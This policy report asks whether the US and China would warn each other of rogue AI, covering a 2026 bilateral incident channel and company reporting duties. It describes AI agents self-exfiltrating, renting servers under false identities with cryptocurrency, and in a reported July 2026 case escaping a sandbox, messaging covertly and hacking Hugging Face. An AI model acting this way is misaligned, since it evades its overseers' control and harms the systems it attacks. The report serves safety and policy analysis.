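# Whether the United States and China would warn each other of rogue AI activity

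## What is a warning of rogue AI activity, and why might it matter?

A warning of rogue AI activity is a message from one government to another that an AI system is acting outside its operators' authorisation, or probably soon will, sent early enough for the recipient to respond. A warning between the United States and China would matter a great deal because they make the world's most powerful AI models, but it would be hard to send because they treat each other as strategic rivals. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, a bilateral line for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Whichever government first has the evidence, called here the detecting state, would still have to decide whether to use the channel to warn the other.

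### What counts as rogue AI activity

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself. Its operator, such as a company or agency, might allow it to use twenty rented servers for a research job. If the agent then opens an account with a second provider and rents two hundred more, that is rogue AI activity, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Researchers more often write about "loss of control", a stricter term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a still stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". These definitions work well for studying catastrophes but poorly for warnings, because a government that waited until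 recovery looked impossible would warn too late for the warning to be of much use. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, ranging from a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards to an agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the world. A useful warning would concern something much more serious than the first but less serious than the second.

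People may also be behind the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could follow from someone deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. Bollinger and colleagues reasonably exclude human misuse from their study, but a detecting state may not be able to exclude it in the first hours, when it can see only servers rented under false names.

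### The resources such a system might seek

A rogue AI would first need computing power, since a model can't do anything unless a computer is running it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-copying into component abilities. These include extracting the model's own files from a controlled environment, installing them on new machines, and obtaining the money or computing power to keep running. An agent could rent computing power from a cloud company or break into someone else's machines.

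Money makes renting possible, and cryptocurrency is the form of money an agent could most easily hold. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) calls acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources", because it is so easy to swap for goods and services.

Credentials are passwords and access keys, and a stolen one gives an agent whatever permissions its owner had. Accounts with cloud, email or payment companies give it an identity for doing business. Bollinger and colleagues sketch a case that combines several of these: an agent inside an AI laboratory requests extra computing power in ways that look routine, copies itself to outside servers with compromised credentials, and later pays its bills with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software bugs. They also describe a simpler route, in which an agent with accounts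 at several commercial AI providers could pay them, under pseudonyms, to run models on its behalf without copying its own files anywhere.

Their list of resources includes labour as well as energy and physical infrastructure. Somebody hired online could pass an identity check or plug in a machine without knowing that the employer was an AI system.

### Why it matters that owners are alert

Nearly everything on that list belongs to someone or passes through a company that can refuse it. A cloud provider that suspects nothing will treat a rogue agent like any other paying customer. If the provider is given an account name, a wallet address and the signature of a suspicious file, its staff can search their records, close the account and reject new applications that match. Security specialists call such traces indicators of compromise. They are easy to send and use, and they can force the agent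 to replace accounts and wallets that took some effort to get.

A warning could also help against break-ins. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model called Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents, exploiting a different software flaw at each hop. An experiment on four machines is very different from an attack on a defended national network. But each hop depended on a flaw, and an owner who knows which flaws an intruder is using can fix those first.

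Delay makes a warning less useful. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, caution that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Human hacking campaigns run for weeks or months, but Bollinger and colleagues think an AI agent could acquire resources in hours. A warning that takes three days to reach the right people may describe accounts the agent has already abandoned. A warning also wouldn't help much against a system that had moved onto private hardware, because outsiders can observe less there, as Bollinger and colleagues point out.

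A government has reason to care whether other governments are alert to rogue AI, because a system that loses its servers in one country can look for servers in another. The first country has then gained a few days at most. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a rogue system from neutralising it, and argues that relaxing containment before the threat is gone would undo the effort, since dormant copies may survive on scattered devices. A live copy abroad poses the same problem on a larger scale. He considers international coordination essential once a system has spread across borders. The alternative he names is for one state to violate another's sovereignty by acting alone inside its territory.

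Rogue AI activity is less remote than it seemed at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. But in July, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) went into OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident.

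### Model weights and attribution

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Producing them takes a lot of computing power, but copying them only requires a file transfer, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Researchers call it self-exfiltration when an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. If the developer then switches off the original, the copy will keep running.

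Weights also complicate attribution, which means finding out which system, developer or state is behind an incident. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with its Qwen models. If investigators found Qwen on a hijacked server in Virginia, they would know which model was running but almost nothing about who started it. Bollinger and colleagues expect investigators to be able to trace an escaped agent's origins early on, through the laboratory that trained it and the setting in which it ran. Tracing it becomes harder as the agent moves onto its own infrastructure.

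In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on exercises they ran at RAND, an American research organisation, which showed how much the response to an attack depends on attribution. In four sessions beginning in spring 2025, current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no known culprit. Players said that if China had done it, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread, but they saw no way to do both. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

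All the players were on the American side, so the exercises don't show how Beijing would reason. They do suggest that warnings have a use beyond alerting server owners. If a government under attack gets an early warning from its rival, with evidence it can check, it has some reason to doubt that the rival is the attacker. Smith and colleagues also recorded steps that players thought worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and hardening the networks of critical infrastructure. A government that received a warning could take these steps before anyone had established the attack's origin.

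### Whose system, and where

The information and requests in a warning depend on whose system has gone rogue and where it is acquiring resources. The table lists the combinations from the detecting state's perspective.

| Whose system | Acquiring resources at home | Acquiring resources in the rival's territory | Acquiring resources elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detecting state's own | It can close the accounts and question the developer itself. A warning tells the rival to look out for copies. | Only the rival can close the accounts. A warning is also an admission. | A third government has to act. A warning tells the rival what may arrive next. |
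| The rival's | It can close the accounts but knows little about the system. A warning is partly a request for the developer's help. | The rival can do everything needed, if it knows. A warning may reveal how closely the detecting state is watching. | Neither holds the servers. The rival's developer can best identify the system. |
| Unknown | It can act on the servers without knowing what else exists. Either side may suspect the other. | The rival may take the activity for an attack by the detecting state. | Both have partial evidence at best, and a third government holds the machines. |

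A case can move from one cell to another. A system first seen at home may turn up in the other country the same day, and "unknown" may become "ours" partway through the investigation, which would complicate any warning then being drafted to the other government. Theft also makes the rows harder to apply, because a model trained by one country's developer may be run by someone who stole its weights.

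### One system in two countries

Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin rents forty servers from a hosting company in Ohio and sixty from another in Guizhou, a province in south-west China. It opens both accounts with false identity papers and pays in cryptocurrency. An American agency notices the servers in Ohio.

Suppose Washington does not warn Beijing. The agency has the Ohio company shut the machines down, keeps a copy of what was on them, and sends the wallet address to other American providers. The sixty servers in Guizhou keep running, because the company there has no reason to look at them and no American official can order it to. By Wednesday the agent has a new wallet and is applying for servers in Texas. Meanwhile, a Chinese security team investigating stolen passwords traces part of the traffic to an address in Ohio and begins to wonder whether American intelligence is involved.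 Washington could try to break into the Guizhou servers and disable them, but if Chinese defenders caught it, their suspicion would look well founded.

Now suppose Washington sends a short message on Monday night with the wallet address, the file signature and the name on the Guizhou account. Chinese officials can find the sixty servers, and perhaps others the Americans didn't know about. The two governments can agree on a time to shut down every copy at once, so that none is left to rent replacements. Each can tell its own providers what the next application will probably look like. The Chinese team investigating the stolen passwords can also check whether the AI took them.

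Beijing could instead detect the agent in Guizhou first, while Washington doesn't know it is running in Ohio. In either case, a warning alone would not stop the agent. The country receiving the warning might not believe it, or might keep the agent running for a while to study it, and removing the agent from servers in a third country would require that country's government to help. But without a warning, the country that detects the agent can remove it only from servers on its own territory.

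### Would rivals talk?

Some observers expect the shared danger to be enough to make the two countries warn each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that a notification system does not need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) cites earlier cases in which rival powers contained nuclear and cyber threats. A contributor to a publication from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, reports that Chinese and American experts in unofficial talks increasingly recognise that some AI risks are too large for any one country. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response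 Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This is all good evidence that people on both sides take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that an official would warn the other country during a real incident.

Others expect the rivalry to prevail. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that states are wary even of joint safety research because it can advance the other side's capabilities or expose sensitive information. A warning can certainly expose such information too. Suspicion of motives is another obstacle. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, recounts that Beijing has dismissed some American alarm about AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. An official who reads general warnings that way may read a specific one the same way. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok,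 thought both countries could easily set up a notification system but doubted whether they would use it effectively. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, granted that discussing loss of control with so fierce a competitor "might seem a fool's errand", but still thought it more foolish not to try.

Nuclear history offers some support for both sides. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to lower the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It did not manage to do the same with China, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing, and RAND partly attributes the failure to the two countries' lack of earlier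 dealings.

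## What have the United States and China agreed about warning each other?

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a bilateral line for AI incidents. Neither has published a promise to warn the other. The public record consists of three sentences in an American fact sheet, three very similar sentences in a Chinese statement, and remarks by officials, most of them American.

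### The talks that came first

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while President Biden was in office. *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, partly blames the choice of delegates. It argues that Beijing greatly limited what the two sides could discuss by sending foreign ministry diplomats instead of engineers and scientists.

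In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping reached one agreement about AI, which was that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covered how each government would run its own forces, and didn't require either to tell the other about an accident.

The subject came up again under President Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In July the newspaper cited a Reuters report that the first round would probably take place before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Former American officials who favoured such talks told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that they would give Washington valuable insight into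 Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of revealing this information also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

### From "notification mechanism" to "communication channel"

The first round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two teams discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

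Beijing was slower to commit itself in public. On 24 September a reporter asked whether the Chinese foreign ministry could confirm a stronger statement by Bessent, that the two sides had already agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline for AI incidents. TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to what China had already published about the trade talks and suggested asking "the competent department", without naming it.

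Even on the last day of the summit, the outcome was unclear to close observers. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included one. The state news agency Xinhua published China's version on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The table compares the two governments' wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

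| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
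| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Beijing used "AI" throughout its text. This probably doesn't change what the channel covers, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could still cause confusion, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who knew that meaning might think that an "SI incident" had to involve such a system.

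More importantly, both governments' texts replace the *notification* mechanism Bessent had proposed with a *communication* channel. "Notification" suggests that somebody is expected to notify. A government can use a communication channel to send a warning, ask a question or deny responsibility, or not use it at all, without breaking any published commitment. Neither government has explained why the word changed. Beijing may have resisted the stronger term, or the drafters may have preferred the looser one.

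### The speech of 10 November and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent returned to the stronger meaning in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials also to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said one aim of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

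This is the clearest public description of the channel as a means of warning, but it comes from only one side. Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, which suggests that it was not yet in use. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, published two days later by the minor news site EconoTimes, also describes the channel as still in development.

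Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and always keep AI under human control, according to the official readout in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump named "super intelligence" among the areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The leaders were still using different terms eight weeks after they had supposedly settled on one word.

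Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing understands the pledge the same way, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese readout includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

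Neither of these accounts of Shenzhen, the Chinese readout of 19 November and the report of Bessent's interview on 20 November, mentions the incident channel or the AI dialogue session that the two governments had scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, and a working line between the governments could exist without being reported. But at the end of November 2026, these accounts gave no reason to assume that an American official with an urgent message about a rogue AI could have phoned a Chinese counterpart whose job was to answer. The leaders' next chance to announce progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

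### What the two governments have left open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear from the start which incidents would justify a message or what kind of notice each side would give. Bessent's remarks narrow the range of incidents only slightly, to those that are serious or could affect national security. In the example of the agent that rents forty servers in Ohio and sixty in Guizhou, nobody has been hurt when the Americans first notice it. One official might call it serious because it is spreading, and another might pass it to the police as a case of false identity papers. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was plainly serious, but Washington could have regarded it as a domestic matter.

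Other incidents could be dangerous without involving rogue AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to help assess the ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The blogger thinks this near miss led to the incident channel. His only evidence is that the story appeared two days before the New York talks, and neither government has connected the near miss to the channel. The case is still a useful test of the wording, because most people would call it an AI incident even though the chatbot stayed under its operators' control throughout.

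According to the same commentary, the vagueness could lead to a dispute over who decides whether a threat is serious enough for a warning, and whether each country may set its own threshold. If each may, a government that kept quiet could always say afterwards that the incident fell below its threshold. The blogger expects Beijing to insist on reciprocity so that Washington can't define the terms alone.

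The governments also have not said whose systems the channel covers. EconoTimes describes it as a line for serious incidents involving each country's own models. If that is right, Washington would report on American models and Beijing on Chinese ones, and a system of unknown origin would fall outside the arrangement until someone identified where it came from. The published phrase, "AI incidents", could cover a state's own systems, its rival's and anyone else's. This matters because a government might be willing to report on its rival's system but refuse to admit that its own had escaped, or the reverse.

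Another gap is who would staff the line. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has led for the United States. R Street argued before the Beijing summit that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". He Lifeng handled the New York talks for China, but according to Huxiu, Beijing has not publicly assigned the line to any ministry. Senior economic officials can negotiate a channel, but whoever answers it has to be able to understand a list of wallet addresses and file signatures at any hour, and know who can order a hosting company to act on it.

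The texts published so far also set no deadline for replying to a message, or even for confirming that it has arrived. Beijing could take two days to acknowledge a warning from Washington without breaching them. Bollinger and colleagues thought an AI agent might gather resources within hours, so by then the warning would be nearly useless.

The AI safety channel may also overlap with a second line. In the same September statement, the Chinese government said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a rogue AI broke into a military network, either line might seem the right one to use. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". These gaps may only mean that officials had not yet worked out the procedures,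 which governments often do after announcing a mechanism at a summit. But whether a warning goes out would depend on these unanswered points, and they will be harder to settle if an incident happens first.

### How observers have read the deal

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, thinks that a notification system needs only a shared sense of vulnerability. The circumstances of the agreement support him on one point, that rivals can agree to build a channel without trusting each other. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Beijing rejected the charge but still came to New York, according to Huxiu. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept controls on chip exports off the agenda, and in November the Commerce Department tightened those controls in the same week that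 the presidents met in Shenzhen. The agreement is weaker evidence that the two countries would use the channel, because a real warning might require a great deal more sacrifice than agreeing to build one, which required almost none.

Manoj Harjani has roughly the same doubts about the arrangement's use. He was also concerned that it leaves out companies, which is at least as serious an objection.

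Companies train the models, and other companies own most of the servers that a rogue agent would try to rent. If none of these companies report rogue activity to a government, it has no information to pass on to the other country.

R Street's essay predates the deal but offers a standard for judging it. The think tank welcomes talks with China but opposes any binding limits on AI, citing two past treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that an AI treaty would carry a high risk of both problems, because an outsider can't tell a research programme that obeys a treaty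 from one that breaks it. It prefers the example of the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which was valuable because it kept adversaries in contact during crises.

By that standard, the September agreement is nearly ideal apart from the Treasury's role, because it creates a communication channel without restricting anyone's research. But R Street's worry about cheating also applies to warnings, since a government that hides an incident looks the same from outside as one that hasn't had one. That problem remains whether the channel is binding or voluntary.

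Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" and less reliant on the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Kelly and colleagues argue similarly in their title that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Both views depend on meetings continuing after the summits.

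### Trump, Xi and global rules

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed that the technology must develop under human control. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

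On 28 September, a foreign reporter told Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism looked like the American approach, with its narrow focus on safety and on warnings between particular parties, and asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) gives the question in full. Guo answered that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (Wu and Feng, 2026) reports him saying that China was also willing to keep in contact with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue and other channels. He did not mention the incident line by name.

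The events of September suggest that Washington is keener than Beijing to exchange warnings. Washington proposed the notification mechanism even though it opposes global rules, and Beijing declined to confirm it four days later despite calling for coordination. The American position is consistent, because a warning doesn't limit what American companies may build. Trump's scepticism could still hinder a warning, since an official who wanted to tell Beijing about a rogue AI might first have to persuade the president that the threat was real. China's general call for coordination may not lead to warnings either, because it commits nobody to reporting a particular incident to the Americans.

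## Would a government learn of rogue AI activity in time to warn anyone?

A government would probably learn of rogue AI activity from a company, and might learn of it late. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own tools but didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the hack until a week after it ended. The first dated sign that the White House knew is from three days later.

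### What the two companies knew

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents without permission to use the internet had found a way onto it by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a test of their hacking ability and allowed the test to continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to a more serious break-in on one of OpenAI's own servers. They rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had been leaving messages for one another, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand how important this was.

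The agents got out again on 8 and 9 July. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and kept their access until 13 July, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company could not identify the model behind the attack. Someone might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model, or downloaded one with published weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the hack had affected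 OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside its own systems that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face about these credentials, two of which it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

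Attribution therefore depended on two companies comparing records. A government agency with both sets of records might have found the match sooner, but OpenAI did not realise until 19 July that it had anything to report.

Nobody yet knew how large the attack had been. Observers first assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators, working for METR, had about 1,300 agent transcripts, each extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Their work covered only the period from 26 June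 to 13 July. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that newer reporting and research suggested a broader operation than the company had acknowledged.

### When governments heard

The FBI was probably the first government agency to know about the hack. Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to Reuters, and Hugging Face's announcement implies that it had made a report by 16 July. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

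On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed, but did not say when (Rozen 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini 2026) noted that the sequence of events inside the federal government remained unclear. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*), but it is not clear when. On 2 September Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that OpenAI's written answers to him did not name any agency it had informed.

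Other officials relied on the news. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from fifteen state attorneys general, who based their account of the hack on public reporting.

No known public record shows that Washington told Beijing about the hack. It may have done so privately, but the two countries had no dedicated line for such warnings. Bessent did not propose one until two months after OpenAI's admission, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

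Chinese officials could read the companies' announcements. On 16 July they would have learned that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked an American company. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens but did not publish network addresses or file signatures that a Chinese defender could search for.

A private warning that week could still have been useful, because OpenAI was still running the agents that Hugging Face had shut out. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI reported shutting down most of the models involved by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An American official who had seen only Hugging Face's evidence might have told Beijing that the incident had ended.

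### The people a warning must pass through

Before one country can warn the other, someone at a company has to recognise rogue AI activity and report it to a national agency. The agency has to convince political leaders that it matters, and the leaders have to decide to tell the other country. Any of them can delay or stop the warning.

In July the longest known delay was inside OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, told the authorities within about three days of shutting the agents out. But a victim's report describes the damage at one company and may contain nothing about who is running the agent, how many copies exist or what else they are attacking. OpenAI, the developer, was the last to find out about the attack, though only it could have answered those questions.

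The agency may also treat the report as evidence of a crime to investigate rather than a danger to warn others about. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the question on 21 July of whether Hugging Face would now withdraw the complaint. An investigator handling a complaint has good reasons to keep the evidence confidential and might not think of using the incident channel.

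The US government was trying to improve information sharing when the hack happened. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, the White House launched a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws that AI had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could help hospitals and banks fix their systems, but it is less clear that anyone would learn of an escaped agent through it. In August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said a flexible structure for sharing information between industry and government still "needs to be built", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Five Democratic senators thought the administration had been too passive about the hack, CyberScoop reported.

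No comparable Chinese case is public, but KQED points out that Chinese developers may have had one and not disclosed it. The same is true of several American and European developers.

### What companies must report, and how fast

The table lists the main reporting duties that might apply to rogue AI activity in the United States, China and the European Union.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
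|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most powerful AI models | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Critical infrastructure companies that its implementing rule covers | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred |
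| China's national cybersecurity incident reporting measures (in force since November 2025) | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Their sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour |
| The same Chinese measures | Most other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive (2022) | Essential and important services, including cloud companies | A national cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
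| EU's AI Act (2024) and its voluntary code of practice (2025) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the act. The code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

California's law addresses this kind of incident most directly, but it did not apply to the Hugging Face hack. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to bring out deception. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI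 has since asked California to strengthen the law, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Even when the law applies, a developer could comply fully without anyone in the federal government learning that its agents had escaped. Companies file reports confidentially through a state portal. The public can't obtain them, and the versions sent to state legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the federal government but doesn't have to.

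The federal act sets a shorter reporting deadline and sends reports to a more useful recipient, but Congress wrote it for attacks on organizations such as power companies and hospitals. Congress left CISA to specify which companies must report, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local notes.

China's deadlines are much shorter. For the two most serious grades of incident, a provincial office must inform the national cyberspace administration within an hour, so the national government should know within five hours of the company discovering the incident. The sector regulators must inform the administration within half an hour. But the measures grade incidents largely by the harm done, such as how many people's data has leaked or how much money a company has lost. The fastest deadlines therefore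 wouldn't help much with an agent that had just started collecting accounts.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to describing rogue AI activity, because the breaches it covers include self-exfiltration. A developer has five days to report after learning that its model was involved. If the code covered this hack, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July, four days after it disclosed the hack publicly. The code may not have covered it, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the model responsible for most of the attack was an internal prototype. Any report would have gone to Brussels, which would have had to decide whether to tell Washington or Beijing.

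These rules leave a larger gap in the example of the agent that rents servers in Ohio and Guizhou. Both accounts were opened with false documents, but the agent pays on time and nobody has hacked the hosting companies, so most of the rules don't require them to report anything. Requiring reports only after harm is reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks, but the best time to warn of rogue AI may be before anyone has been harmed.

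### The shortest and longest delays

OpenAI has set itself much faster targets since the hack. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up something concerning. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

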